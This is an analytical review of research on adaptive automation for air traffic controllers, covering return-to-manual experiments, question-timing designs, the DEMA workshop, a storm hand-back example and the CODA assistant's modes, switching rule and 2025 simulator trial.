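Natalie Griffiths's group at the University of Western Australia looked for such a prediction in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022). "Return to manual" means doing a task that the automation has failed to do. The group had 102 people work with software that solved conflicts in simulated traffic but sometimes missed one, and regularly asked them to rate their workload, fatigue and trust in the software. When people's trust rose, they took longer to deal with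 the next missed conflict, unless they trusted the software less than most participants did. People who were less tired than most responded faster when their fatigue rose. Workload made no difference to how quickly people responded.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, then tested 204 students. Half used the same software as before, which resolved each conflict by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. The other half used a simpler tool that highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same level and left the student to judge which pairs would conflict.

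Each student worked through three 30-minute scenarios, with about eight aircraft in the sector at a time. The automation handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six, and the display still showed it as active when it missed one. The simulation paused every three minutes for ratings from 1 to 10, and the failures came on average about three minutes after a set of ratings. For each failure, the researchers averaged the last two sets of ratings before it and compared the result with the student's average across all three scenarios.

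The table shows what followed when a rating was one point above the person's own average.

| Rating | 2022, software solves conflicts | 2025, software solves conflicts | 2025, software highlights pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | No effect | 1.51 times less likely to resolve the conflict | 2.02 times less likely, and 5.76 s slower |
| Fatigue | 5.24 s faster, in people with low average fatigue | No effect | 1.71 times less likely |
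| Trust | 9.79 s slower, mainly in people with high average trust | No effect | 1.54 times more likely |

The first two columns describe the same software and equally large groups, but none of the 2022 findings held up. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest one reason is that the 2025 students felt busier and more tired, which made a harmful effect of workload easier to detect.

With both 2025 groups combined, students' odds of resolving a missed conflict were 1.75 times lower for each extra point of workload. If a student normally resolves 70% of missed conflicts, that falls to about 57% with one extra point and about 43% with two. This would be a large effect if it were reliable, but the researchers tested four ratings against two outcomes in several ways, so a few results may be due to chance. A busy stretch of traffic could also have raised the workload rating and made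 the next conflict harder to spot, in which case the rating may add little information beyond a traffic count.

The type of automation had a clearer effect. Students whose software solved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the ones it missed than students who had only highlighting. In that time, two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 450 knots, get about 3 NM closer, which is more than half the minimum separation.

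### What a prediction would allow

A system with a good prediction could withdraw some automation while the controller can still cope. The controller would then be following the traffic more closely if the remaining automation failed, and the 12-second difference suggests that this would help. If a controller is likely to handle a planned hand-back badly, the system could keep the task or pass it to a colleague until the workload eases.

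These two uses can conflict. Withdrawing automation gives the controller more to do, and in the 2025 experiment higher workload was associated with more missed conflicts. A system that withdraws automation after workload has already risen would therefore add to the problem it had predicted. It has to withdraw the automation earlier or leave it on. A real failure can't be postponed, so a prediction helps with one only if it leads to a precaution beforehand, such as giving the controller a break or reducing traffic.

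Trust cannot yet be used as a trigger for withdrawing automation. The 2022 result supports withdrawing it when trust rises, but the 2025 result for highlighting suggests that people whose trust rose were coping well. Griffiths and colleagues think the students in the later study may have trusted the tool more because they had learned when it would be wrong.

Choosing better controllers would solve only part of the problem. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024), people who were better at detecting conflicts by hand also stepped in faster and more accurately after a failure, but skill left much of the variation unexplained. In the 2025 experiment, about 63% of the variation in whether students resolved a missed conflict, and 85% of the variation in how quickly they did so, was between failures faced by the same student. Some of that variation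 must arise because some conflicts are harder to see than others.

All of these findings come from students dealing with a mild failure. They had to handle a single conflict that the automation missed while it carried on with the rest, and they never had to take back a whole function. A control centre would also need a substitute for the ratings. Griffiths and colleagues suggest further work on eye tracking and heart-rate variability, although there are known doubts about such signals.

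### Asking before the limit

Software can sometimes detect that it is about to reach a limit. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose a way to use that warning. They start from an observation the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about the "ironies of automation": someone who takes over has to understand both the situation and what the automation was doing about it, which may take longer than handling the situation without automation from the start.

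Their example has two aircraft, SAS123 and KLM456, on crossing paths at the same level. Turning SAS123 slightly right is the most efficient solution, but it would bring the aircraft closer to the next sector than the rules allow (typically 2.5 NM, half the minimum separation). The software has no authority to negotiate an exception. A left turn is safe but longer. The design has four steps:

1. The software identifies the need. It finds the conflict, compares the solutions with the controller's rules and goals, and works out that the best one requires an exception.
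2. It evaluates whether to involve the controller, and if so when and how.
3. The controller reads the question and responds, in this case after deciding whether to call the neighbouring sector.
4. The software carries out the right turn if the controller approves it, and the left turn otherwise.

The second step depends on three moments. Suppose SAS123 must start its turn by 12:10 (the times are invented). Controllers always get a fixed minimum time to think, say two minutes, so the question must appear by 12:08. The controller has also set an earliest time for such questions, which here works out at 12:00. Between 12:00 and 12:08, the software uses eye tracking and workstation activity to detect a moment when the controller is not too busy. If it finds none, it turns the aircraft left without showing the question.

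The software adjusts when it shows questions to the controller because the controller's workload changes from minute to minute. A question that appears as soon as the software detects a problem is in effect an alarm. It may interrupt more urgent work or concern a conflict that never develops, and several early questions can pile up.

The software's requests to the controller keep a fixed level of detail. Nylin and colleagues contrast two wordings of the same problem. In the first, the software reports the conflict and presents the question, "should I turn SAS123 left or right?" To answer, the controller has to examine the traffic and work out what each turn would do. In the second, the software requests permission to fly 1.7 NM closer to the next sector than the rule allows and reports that it has found no conflicting traffic there. The second wording suits a controller who sets goals and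 settles trade-offs while the software handles individual aircraft. Designers choose the level of detail in advance because they expect controllers to keep working at roughly the same level, and because software cannot detect a change of level as it happens. A constant format also lets controllers know what to expect.

This design is sensible for non-critical decisions, where a controller's failure to respond only adds some miles to a flight. Nylin and colleagues leave emergencies to alarms and backup systems. But they go too far in concluding that controllers would not need to monitor the automation. The software can alert controllers only to problems it detects, and Griffiths's students had to find conflicts that the software had missed. The design also requires a live measure of workload and a calibrated limit to compare it with, which earlier projects struggled to provide. Nylin and colleagues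 developed it using a scripted scenario and hypothetical automation.

### What controllers made of DEMA

Controllers tried a variant of it in 2025 as part of DEMA, the Digital Enroute Air Traffic Management Assistant. *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang et al., 2025) describes a one-day workshop in Sweden where two controllers tested two situations in a simulator and a slightly larger group then discussed them. The two most experienced participants had 25 and 35 years in the job. The trial involved few people and did not measure performance, so it is more useful for understanding the controllers' reasons than for judging the system.

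In the first situation, DEMA contacted the controller to coordinate a flight that would pass close to the sector border. In the second, it offered to take charge of one flight and solve its conflicts with three others. Every message had a timer and a default action that applied if the controller did nothing, rather like the veto windows in the CODA assistant.

Controllers thought the border coordination was workable but were much less happy to delegate conflicts to DEMA. The pilot of any other aircraft could request a new route at any time and upset DEMA's plan, and the controllers did not know how DEMA would react. Where each flight in a sector affects the others, controllers can't simply give a machine full responsibility for one of them. The controllers also worried about losing their skills if DEMA handled most situations and returned some of the difficult ones, which would leave them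 doing the hardest work with little recent practice.

They also found the level of detail wrong in both situations. At the border, DEMA showed them too much about traffic in another controller's sector. For the conflicts, it highlighted traffic they would already know about, but did not show which factors it would take into account or how it would adapt if another aircraft changed its route. Fixing the level of detail in advance therefore works only if designers find the right level for each task, and they may need to learn it from controllers.

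The participants then designed a task they would delegate. A pilot flying from Norway to Poland across Sweden wants a direct route, but has to wait, sometimes for 30 minutes, until that route avoids a restricted area. DEMA would keep checking the route and report when it avoided the area. It would also open the existing conflict-checking tool, and the controller would spend about 10 seconds confirming that the route was free of other traffic. Controllers trusted DEMA to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts.

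This hand-back adds very little work for the controller, who gets one flight back with a specific check to do and the right tool already open. If the controller is busy, the aircraft stays on its longer route for a few more minutes.

### A storm and a late hand-back

Storms are harder because they affect many flights at once. *ATC Operations in Weather Avoidance Scenarios* explains that traffic becomes irregular and hard to predict, partly because storm cells keep changing and partly because crews choose their own routes around them. Software that reroutes aircraft could easily reach its limit in these conditions.

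*Analytical Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity in Convective Weather* (Cho, Welch and Underhill, 2011) cites a former controller who said that one reroute takes 45 to 60 seconds. This covers alerting the crew, giving the new route, checking that the crew repeats it correctly and coordinating with the next sector. The paper's model sets the sustainable limit at 80% of the controller's time.

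Suppose a sector has 12 aircraft, each crossing it in 15 minutes. With the model's average values, background work, recurring tasks and passing aircraft between sectors take about 43% of the controller's time, excluding conflicts. A storm then forces one flight off its planned route every three minutes. Rerouting each flight takes 50 seconds, which adds 28%. The total is 71%, which is busy but sustainable.

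Suppose software has been handling these flights. It keeps them on temporary headings while it waits for a gap in the storm, but after 15 minutes the gap closes and it returns all five flights to the controller at once. The five reroutes still add up to 250 seconds of work, but they are all due immediately, and a new one still arrives every three minutes. A controller working without a pause has 29% of the time left for the backlog and needs about 14 minutes to clear it. Clearing it within the 80% limit would take about 45 minutes.

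Even if the controller does nothing but issue reroutes, the fifth crew hears nothing for the first 200 seconds, and at 480 knots its aircraft flies about 27 NM in that time. Crews approaching a storm will call the controller before then, and each call further delays the reroutes.

The calculation also assumes that the controller knows the traffic, which is unlikely after the software has made the decisions for 15 minutes. Some information on the screen may be wrong too. Airservices Australia (2016) counted 22 safety reports from 30 days of bad weather in which aircraft left their routes without a clearance, strayed further than their clearance allowed, or reported being back on route when they were not. A premature "back on route" message automatically removes the off-track information from the aircraft's label, so the controller may apply the wrong separation.

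Earlier notice would spread the same work over 15 minutes and give the centre time to reduce the traffic. *How storms rain on our parade* (2023), from the British air traffic control provider NATS, describes temporary limits on the number of aircraft in a sector, which have to be carefully timed. A limit imposed after the hand-back could keep the backlog from growing but would not remove the five aircraft already there.

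The approach Nylin and colleagues propose could help if the software prompted the controller to make one decision for the whole group while the gap was still open, such as whether the next flights may pass south of the storm through the neighbouring sector. The controller might then need to make one call to that sector instead of five. Prompting for each flight separately would work less well, even with a fixed time to think before each aircraft's turn, because all five decisions would be due by the time the gap closed.

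## The CODA assistant: three modes and the rules for moving between them

In the storm example, the software kept five flights until it ran out of options and then returned them all at once. With a written rule for changing modes, it could return work earlier and in smaller amounts. CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant), a European project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026, produced an unusually detailed rule. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can take over some of an en-route controller's routine tasks. Software switches the assistant between three modes according to the traffic, the tasks that are due and an estimate of the controller's mental state.

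The project's plans became more modest over time. CODA's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) assumed that reliable AI assistants would be available for routine and complex tasks, including making and carrying out decisions, and listed conflict resolution as a possible use. In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues then drew up 14 principles for dividing the work and discussed them with three former controllers. The paper provisionally assumed that the controller could not override the assistant. The 2026 design restricts the assistant to non-critical support and lets the controller refuse its help or take tasks back.

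### Manual, Proactive-Light and Proactive-Strong

In Manual mode, the assistant monitors the traffic and informs the controller, who decides how to divide the tasks. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over particular tasks and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes over eligible tasks, notifies the controller and gives them a short time to veto.

The two proactive modes differ most when the controller does not respond to a proposal. In Proactive-Light the task stays with the controller, while in Proactive-Strong it passes to the assistant, so the modes match levels 5 and 6 on the National Research Council's scale. A controller who is too busy to read a proposal gets no help from Proactive-Light. Proactive-Strong can help without a response, but it may take a task without the controller noticing.

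Controllers can also reclaim a task after the veto period ends, as long as the assistant has not started carrying it out. Veyrié and colleagues call the start of execution the commit point. Reclaiming a task after that point makes the controller responsible for it again but does not undo anything, so any correction takes an ordinary instruction or phone call.

Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes because two would not distinguish recommending from acting, and with more than three, controllers might lose track of which one was active. They describe CODA as a hybrid of adaptive and adaptable automation. The software starts most mode changes, but controllers can refuse them or choose Manual mode themselves.

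### Tasks the assistant may take over

A task must meet five conditions before the assistant can take it. It must not create, change or replace a clearance that keeps aircraft apart or is otherwise critical to safety, and it must have no immediate effect on separation. Its duration and consequences must be limited. The controller must be able to see, interrupt and reverse it. Finally, nothing about the current traffic, coordination with other sectors or radio communication may make delegation ambiguous.

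| Task | What the assistant can do | When the task stays with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an aircraft's transponder code | Notice that a change is due, prepare it or take it over | The change is part of an abnormal situation |
| Assigning a standard arrival route | Recommend the usual route | The route would help resolve a conflict, or the arrival sequence is unstable |
| Giving pilots routine information, such as weather | Prepare a reminder | The information is ambiguous or critical to safety |
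| Preparing to transfer a flight to the next sector | Track what is pending and prepare it for confirmation | The sectors are still negotiating, or the conditions are unusual |
| Adjusting speed or route to smooth the flow | Recommend a change | The change keeps aircraft apart |

The last row shows how difficult the boundary is to apply. Slowing an aircraft by 20 knots may be eligible if it smooths the flow, but not if it prevents a conflict. The software would have to identify the controller's reason for the change, and neither AISA's software nor the Delft system could infer a controller's intentions.

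When the assistant "takes over" a task, the software only moves the item to the assistant's side of the screen and marks it as the assistant's. The assistant has no authority to issue clearances that affect separation or to talk freely to pilots, so it is unclear who would give a pilot a new transponder code. If the controller still has to make the call, the assistant saves them the effort of remembering the task but doesn't reduce their radio time.

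### Why conflict detection stays with the controller

The assistant does not take over conflict detection, even though many control centres already have software for it. Veyrié and colleagues argue that detecting a conflict is closely tied to monitoring separation, to the controller's plan for the traffic and to the choice of solution. If the assistant took over detection, the controller would have to solve problems without having followed how they developed.

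Griffiths's experiments support this caution: students who had relied on software to solve conflicts were slower to deal with the ones it missed. But controllers handled conflicts least reliably in AISA's comparison. CODA's assistant leaves conflicts to the controller and existing alerts, so it can help with them only by freeing the controller's time.

The exclusion also covers every flight in a known or suspected conflict, even for routine tasks, which limits how much work the assistant can remove when traffic is hardest. Suppose a sector holds 15 aircraft, and three separate conflicts involve six of them. The conflicts can raise the traffic index and move the assistant to a more active mode, but only the other nine flights remain eligible, and they probably need the least attention. This limit is reasonable because the exclusion keeps responsibility clear.

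### Scores, limits and waiting times

The switching rule uses three indices. The traffic index rises with the number and density of aircraft and with how many are about to enter the sector. The task index rises with the routine tasks the controller is handling or has pending. The mental-state index draws on estimates of workload, stress, fatigue, vigilance and drowsiness, and a high value means the controller needs more support. Each index has a current level and a predicted level for the near future, both rated 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high).

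For each index *X*, the software calculates a score

*S*(*X*) = *w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂

where *X*₁ is the present level, *X*₂ is the predicted level, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. The overall score is the highest of the three:

*S* = max(*S*(traffic), *S*(tasks), *S*(mental state))

If the mental-state estimate is missing, or the software's confidence in it is below a set minimum, the software leaves it out and takes the higher of the other two.

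Each proactive mode has a limit for entering and a limit for leaving. The score must stay beyond the limit for a minimum time before the mode changes. Veyrié and colleagues give no values for the limits, weights or times, so the numbers in this table are invented.

| Change of mode | Score required | Invented values | Role of the mental-state reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual to Proactive-Light | At or above the entry limit | 2.0 for 2 minutes | None |
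| Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong | At or above the entry limit | 2.5 for 2 minutes | Must also be reliable |
| Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light | At or below the exit limit | 1.9 for 4 minutes | Losing it is enough to cause the change |
| Proactive-Light to Manual | At or below the exit limit | 1.5 for 4 minutes | Losing it is enough to cause the change |

As Veyrié and colleagues recommend, the invented limits are higher for Proactive-Strong than for Proactive-Light, and the invented wait before reducing automation is at least as long as the wait before increasing it.

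### A peak in traffic, step by step

Suppose the weights are 0.4 for the present and 0.6 for the prediction, which are also invented. Each index then has nine possible scores.

| | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low now** | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| **Medium now** | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| **High now** | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

For example, traffic alone sets the overall score when a controller has few routine tasks and a reliable, low mental-state reading. At 10:00, traffic is at level 2 and the predicted level is 3. The score is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, which is above both entry limits. After two minutes, the assistant enters Proactive-Light and starts to recommend tasks it could take. If the score stays there for two more minutes, the assistant enters Proactive-Strong at 10:04.

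By 10:15 traffic has reached level 3 and the prediction has dropped to 2, giving a score of 2.4. That is too low to enter Proactive-Strong but well above the limit for leaving it, so the assistant stays in that mode. At 10:20 traffic is at level 2 with a prediction of 1, and the score falls to 1.4. The assistant returns to Proactive-Light at 10:24 and to Manual at 10:28.

This timetable assumes that the wait restarts after each mode change, which the printed rule does not specify. If the wait does not restart, the score will already have been below both exit limits for four minutes at 10:24. The assistant could then go straight from Proactive-Strong to Manual, and the controller would have to take on all the remaining work at once.

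The gap between the entry and exit limits creates hysteresis, meaning that the assistant's mode depends on past scores as well as the current one. A score of 2.0 keeps the assistant in Proactive-Light while traffic is building, but in Proactive-Strong while traffic is easing. The gap is necessary because the assistant's help changes the measurements. According to CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025), the project's software recalculates the controller's predicted mental state after the controller delegates a flight.

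Suppose the mental-state index is at level 2 now and is predicted to reach level 3. Its score of 2.6 has moved the assistant into Proactive-Strong. The assistant's help lowers the predicted level to 2 and the score to 2.0. With a single limit of 2.5, the assistant would step down, the predicted level would rise again, and the cycle would repeat. With an exit limit of 1.9, the assistant keeps helping because the score is still above the limit.

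Waiting times prevent mode changes in response to brief fluctuations, such as a prediction that jumps to 3 for one minute and then drops back. Kaber and colleagues' gauge rule lacked this protection. However, waiting also delays help when a surge arrives that the software did not predict. The controller then works for two minutes before the assistant offers help and for four before it takes tasks on its own. A longer wait before the assistant reduces its help does less harm, and it fits the finding by Edwards and colleagues that workload ratings can stay raised after a peak.

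The weight on the prediction creates a different risk. When traffic is heavy but predicted to become light, the score is only 1.8, so the assistant prepares to leave Proactive-Strong while the sector is still full. Much of the traffic will have left by the end of the four minutes if the prediction is right, but otherwise the controller has to resume the routine work at the peak.

The rule also doesn't depend on what the controller is doing at the time, so a CODA mode can change in the middle of a difficult radio exchange. In the design by Nylin and colleagues, the system looks for a suitable moment to present a question.

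### Where the printed rule and the text disagree

Veyrié and colleagues also explain the rule in words and with an example, but the printed conditions give different results when applied to a few simple situations.

| Situation | Printed conditions | Accompanying text |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic, no reliable mental-state reading | Alternates between Manual and Proactive-Light | Proactive-Light at most, or Manual if that is the chosen safety policy |
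| Light traffic, few tasks, strained controller | Proactive-Strong | Mental state supports an increase when traffic or task load also shows demand |
| Heavy traffic, few tasks, controller coping well | Proactive-Strong | Heavy traffic leads to Proactive-Strong when task load is also high |

The loss of a reading is the most serious case for hand-back. Suppose the assistant is in Proactive-Strong at peak traffic, with a score of 3.0, when the software can no longer get a reliable reading from the controller's brain signals. The assistant drops to Proactive-Light without a waiting period and then, because the reading is still missing, immediately to Manual. Neither the traffic nor the controller has changed, but the controller has to take back the assistant's tasks. Controllers can assign items to the assistant by hand in Manual mode, but doing so takes attention when they have least to spare.

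After two minutes in Manual, the assistant returns to Proactive-Light, because traffic still scores 3.0 and entering that mode requires no mental-state reading. It then drops back to Manual because the reading is missing. With the invented values, this would happen about ten times in twenty minutes. The gap between the limits and the waiting times on the score cannot stop this cycle, because the drop to Manual does not depend on the score. A minimum stay in each mode would slow the cycle but not stop it.

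The same fault would affect a centre with no sensors, although Veyrié and colleagues call the mental-state index optional. They probably meant to allow Proactive-Light without it, since the assistant in their example recommends tasks in that situation. Removing the reading from the rule's last condition would allow this. A centre that prefers Manual mode would instead need to block entry to Proactive-Light while the reading is missing. In either case, the assistant could finish the routine tasks it already has before the mode changes, so that a loose electrode does not cause a sudden hand-back.

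Readings of doubtful quality may be common. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports that CODA's sensors assessed all the mental states reliably in real time, but that predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate than those of workload and fatigue and changed too little. Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States*, only partially validated the model's initial parameters in simulations. If the minimum confidence required is high, the software will therefore often discard readings, but if it is low, a poor prediction could change the mode.

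### What happens when mental state sets the score

Because the assistant takes the maximum, any one index can raise the level of automation by itself. With traffic and tasks at 1 and both mental-state levels at 3, the overall score is 3.0, and the assistant reaches Proactive-Strong after four minutes. The limits on delegation would still prevent it from handling a conflict, but it would take routine tasks away from a controller who has few of them.

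This could do harm if the controller is drowsy instead of overloaded. MINIMA's system returned work when vigilance fell, to keep the controller engaged. CODA's index rises with drowsiness as well as workload, so CODA would take work away from the same drowsy controller. Marsman and colleagues had listed overload and underload as separate states and wanted each mode to counteract the harmful effects of the controller's state. But a single number from 1 to 3 cannot show whether the controller needs more work or less.

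Marsman and colleagues consulted former controllers, who also pointed out that some stress makes a controller more efficient. The researchers therefore proposed that the assistant consider how effective the controller's actions are, to distinguish useful stress from harmful stress. The 2026 rule does not consider effectiveness.

Entering Proactive-Strong requires a reliable mental-state reading, but the reading does not have to show strain. A rested controller who is handling heavy traffic well can therefore lose tasks because the sensors are working properly. In the example Veyrié and colleagues give, however, the reading does show reduced capacity, along with high traffic and task load.

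One correction would be to calculate the score from traffic and tasks only, and to enter Proactive-Strong only when a reliable reading also shows overload. Signs of underload would then need a separate rule. These changes would match the text better, but a controller whose strain the sensors miss would have to approve each task, even in the heaviest traffic.

Using the maximum also hides combined pressure. A controller with medium traffic, medium task load and medium strain scores 2.0, the same as one with medium traffic alone. With an average, two low values could hide one that is dangerously high.

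### A decision tree for 729 states

Each of the three indices has a present and a predicted level, both rated from 1 to 3, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible states. That is too many to review one by one or teach to controllers, so Veyrié and colleagues used machine learning to build a decision tree, which sorts the states by applying a short series of tests. For example, it may check whether predicted traffic is high and then whether task load is at least medium. Each path ends in a recommendation to increase automation, decrease it or leave it unchanged.

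They suggest a maximum depth of four questions. Such a tree has at most 16 endings, so each covers 46 states on average, and no recommendation can depend on more than four of the six levels. Designers can print the tree as if-then rules, look for unsafe branches and correct them. The tree's main purpose is to allow this review, because the score and its limits decide the mode while the controller is working.

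Veyrié and colleagues also want to use the path through the tree to explain each change to the controller. This explanation could be wrong, because the tree's inputs include neither the current mode nor how long the score has been high. For example, when all six levels are 2, the score is 2.0. With the invented limits, that score raises automation in Manual mode but changes nothing in the other two modes, and the tree can give only one recommendation for both cases. A record of which index crossed which limit would be a safer basis for the explanation, and the switching rule can already provide it.

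To tune the policy, the researchers used short online questionnaires to collect 215 judgements, each matching a combination of traffic, task load and mental state with a recommended change in automation. Respondents included project partners, engineering students, student controllers and expert controllers. Their judgements can show where designers and users disagree, but there are too few to settle the rule. Even if each judgement covered a different state, together they would cover only 29% of the 729 possible states. If the questions did not separate present from predicted levels, there would be about eight judgements for each of 27 combinations, but no evidence about how to weigh the prediction.

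The answers also reflect what people consider appropriate when they read a description of a situation. They do not show what would help a controller in that situation. Veyrié and colleagues treat the answers as preliminary input and rely more on their workshops with expert controllers.

### What the controller sees

The final prototype shows each flight as a card in one of two columns, one for the controller and one for CODA. The card moves to the other column when responsibility changes. A vertical timeline shows when tasks are due, with horizontal lines marking the deadlines for reviewing them or carrying them out. The controller can act on one task, all the tasks for a flight, or all tasks of the same type.

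A small triangle summarises the traffic, task and mental-state indices, with the present state in grey and the predicted one in blue. When the assistant proposes or makes a change, the controller sees a short notice of what has changed, which flight it affects, why it is happening now, what will happen next and what the controller can do. Controllers can ask for more explanation. Those in the workshops did not want more than this by default, because reading explanations takes time away from the traffic.

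They did want the information on the radar screen, with a CODA symbol beside any value the assistant had changed. The prototype used a separate display for technical reasons. A separate display makes it obvious which information comes from the assistant, but controllers have to check it as well as the radar screen. Putting everything on the radar screen saves that effort, but without clear marking a controller could mistake the assistant's suggestion for established information.

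### What the workshops changed

The workshops took place between November 2023 and October 2024 at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse. Eight expert en-route controllers took part, four in the first workshop and two in each of the others. All were ENAC instructors with more than 15 years' experience. Three student controllers and two engineering students also attended. This sample is enough to find problems in a design, but not to establish what controllers in general will accept.

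Two controllers attended the last workshop, which produced the most specific requirements. They rejected the prototype's five-second veto as much too short and said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. A scan takes long enough that a five-second notice could appear and disappear before the controller next looks at that flight. Even 15 seconds may be too short during a radio call. The Delft advice also had a 15-second countdown, but the participants did not have to use a radio.

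The controllers also proposed that they be able to take back a task at any time before the assistant starts it. For many routine tasks, this is more useful than a longer veto period. If a flight will not need a new transponder code for three minutes, the controller can have most of that time to object. A fixed countdown matters more when the task is due almost immediately, and requiring approval may be better in those cases.

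The controllers wanted a timeline showing mode changes five to six minutes into the past and the future, because a change affects how they plan the next five minutes. They found three minutes uncomfortable. A timeline this long is hard to combine with the switching rule, because the score at any moment includes a prediction. To know the score five minutes from now, the software has to predict the traffic beyond that. The project's prototype predicted only five minutes ahead, and a full five-minute preview would need predictions up to ten minutes ahead.

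For hand-backs, a simpler solution is to use the waiting time as notice. As soon as the score falls below an exit limit, the software could announce that tasks will return in five minutes unless traffic picks up again. The assistant would keep its tasks a little longer than necessary, which is usually harmless. The same delay before increasing automation would make help arrive too late in a sudden surge. The software can't give advance notice of a sensor failure, which is another reason a lost reading shouldn't return tasks immediately.

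The controllers were wary of seeing their own mental state on the screen. They preferred a simple warning such as "FATIGUE", with details available only on request, and suggested alerting the supervisor when a controller is overloaded or tired. A supervisor can, for example, arrange a break, which none of the three modes can do. The project's earlier plans also included requests to split a sector between two teams, according to CORDIS.

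They also warned that they would not use an assistant they had to keep checking, and recommended moderate use so that controllers keep their skills. These wishes partly conflict, because controllers will use an assistant heavily if it needs no checking.

### A routine task can become critical

At the last workshop, the controllers sorted tasks into critical, non-critical and conditional. Some tasks did not fit permanently into any group. For example, managing aircraft in a holding pattern could be critical or not depending on how many were waiting. Veyrié and colleagues are stricter than the controllers and never allow the assistant to handle a holding clearance.

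The former controllers in the earlier study suggested that "critical" could also mean that a task needs action within a limited time. They thought CODA could help considerably with such tasks. Under the 2026 design, an urgent task may be eligible if it is routine and does not affect separation, but urgency leaves less time for a veto. The two meanings therefore need separate rules, one for whether the assistant may take a task and one for how much notice it must give.

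An ordinary task can also be unsuitable because of context the software cannot detect. A controller may be delaying an instruction to keep several options open for the landing sequence, waiting for a pilot to read back a clearance, or expecting two aircraft to come close although no tool has predicted a conflict yet. The pending task then looks neglected, even though the controller has deliberately left it alone. The controller can ignore the proposal in Proactive-Light, but has to notice and stop it in Proactive-Strong, when the mode indicates that workload is probably high.

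The researchers simplified the assistant for a simulator trial in March 2025. It handled whole flights instead of individual tasks, and CODA describes a plan to propose each flight two to five minutes before it entered the sector. A simple algorithm triggered the automation. Bonelli reports that controllers had to approve each proposal in the low-autonomy setting, while in the high-autonomy setting the system assigned flights automatically and controllers could take them back. The trial could therefore test whether controllers would share traffic with an assistant, but not whether the limits and waiting times in the 2026 rule return tasks at the right moment.

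## CODA's 2025 simulator trial: why measured workload did not fall

CODA's trial in March 2025 tested whether sharing traffic with an AI assistant makes a controller's job easier. Bonelli, who coordinated the project, reports that controllers were more vigilant, less stressed and less tired, but their mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli says this was because they were still learning the system and had to monitor the flights the AI was handling. Practice should reduce the effort of learning the system, but the need to monitor those flights comes from how the prototype divided the work.

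### Four controllers and a simulated AI

The trial ran from 17 to 21 March in Madrid at CRIDA, a Spanish research centre for air traffic management. Four controllers from IFATCA, the controllers' federation, worked realistic traffic on a EUROCONTROL simulator and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. A yellow circle on the radar screen marked each flight the AI was handling.

The trial used three traffic patterns. In one, traffic built up gradually. In another, it declined after a busy period, which let the researchers study recovery. The third had two sharp peaks with medium traffic between them. Comparing these patterns could show whether help comes in time and when it should end, but Bonelli reports only overall results.

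The prototype gave the AI whole flights, either automatically or with the controller's approval, depending on the autonomy setting. In the set-up that CODA describes, another controller played the part of the AI at a second console with a copy of the assistant's display, which researchers call a "Wizard of Oz" method. This suited the project, which was developing the system for deciding when to share work rather than the AI that would do it. But it means the controllers were monitoring a competent colleague's decisions, not software that might fail in unfamiliar ways.

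The simulator became unstable when other programs read live data from it, so a tablet app recorded the controller's actions for the software that predicted upcoming tasks. The simulator also differed from the controllers' usual equipment and could lack some of that equipment's warnings, so the controllers had to learn the simulator as well as the assistant.

### What changed during the trial

| Measure | Result reported by Bonelli |
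|---|---|
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Vigilance | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Situation awareness | Improved |
| Conflicts | Fewer in peak traffic |
| Operational efficiency | Slightly better |
| Cost efficiency | No measurable improvement |
| Throughput (flights handled) | No measurable change |

Bonelli's presentation gives the direction of each change but not its size, so the drop in stress could be large or barely detectable. It also mentions statistical significance only for workload. The contrast between unchanged workload and improved vigilance may therefore come partly from applying a stricter standard to workload.

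The reduction in conflicts is encouraging, but the second controller may explain it. Two qualified people sharing a busy sector should miss fewer conflicts than one, whatever rule divides the flights between them. The result supports sharing traffic with a capable partner, but provides little evidence about whether software could be that partner.

The throughput result was almost inevitable, because the researchers set the traffic in advance and controllers couldn't handle more flights than the scenario contained. Bonelli still expects CODA to allow an increase in capacity. Controllers would need more spare attention to handle the additional flights, and the workload result does not show that they had it.

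The automation could have saved controllers time without lowering their measured workload if they used that time to do the job better. Controllers with time to spare often recheck flights that have no conflict and try to improve their routes. The slight gain in efficiency fits this explanation, though Bonelli does not propose it.

### Measuring and predicting the controller's state

The prototype needed estimates of the controller's current state and of their state a few minutes later. To estimate the current state, CODA specified a headset with eight electrodes to record brain activity and a second device to measure pulse and skin conductance. Software compared these signals with each controller's calibration data. Every minute, it rated workload, stress and fatigue as low, medium or high, and vigilance as low or high.

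Bonelli calls the readings from brain signals reliable but does not explain what the researchers checked them against.

The software's predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well. Its predictions of stress and vigilance were weaker, probably because it used only the list of flights and the simulation time. Workload depends heavily on traffic, and fatigue on time at work, but stress and vigilance depend more on the person and on events the list does not include, such as a pilot misunderstanding an instruction.

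With those inputs, the software would give two controllers with the same flights the same forecast unless its settings were adjusted for each person. Without that adjustment, the forecast is closer to task load than to workload.

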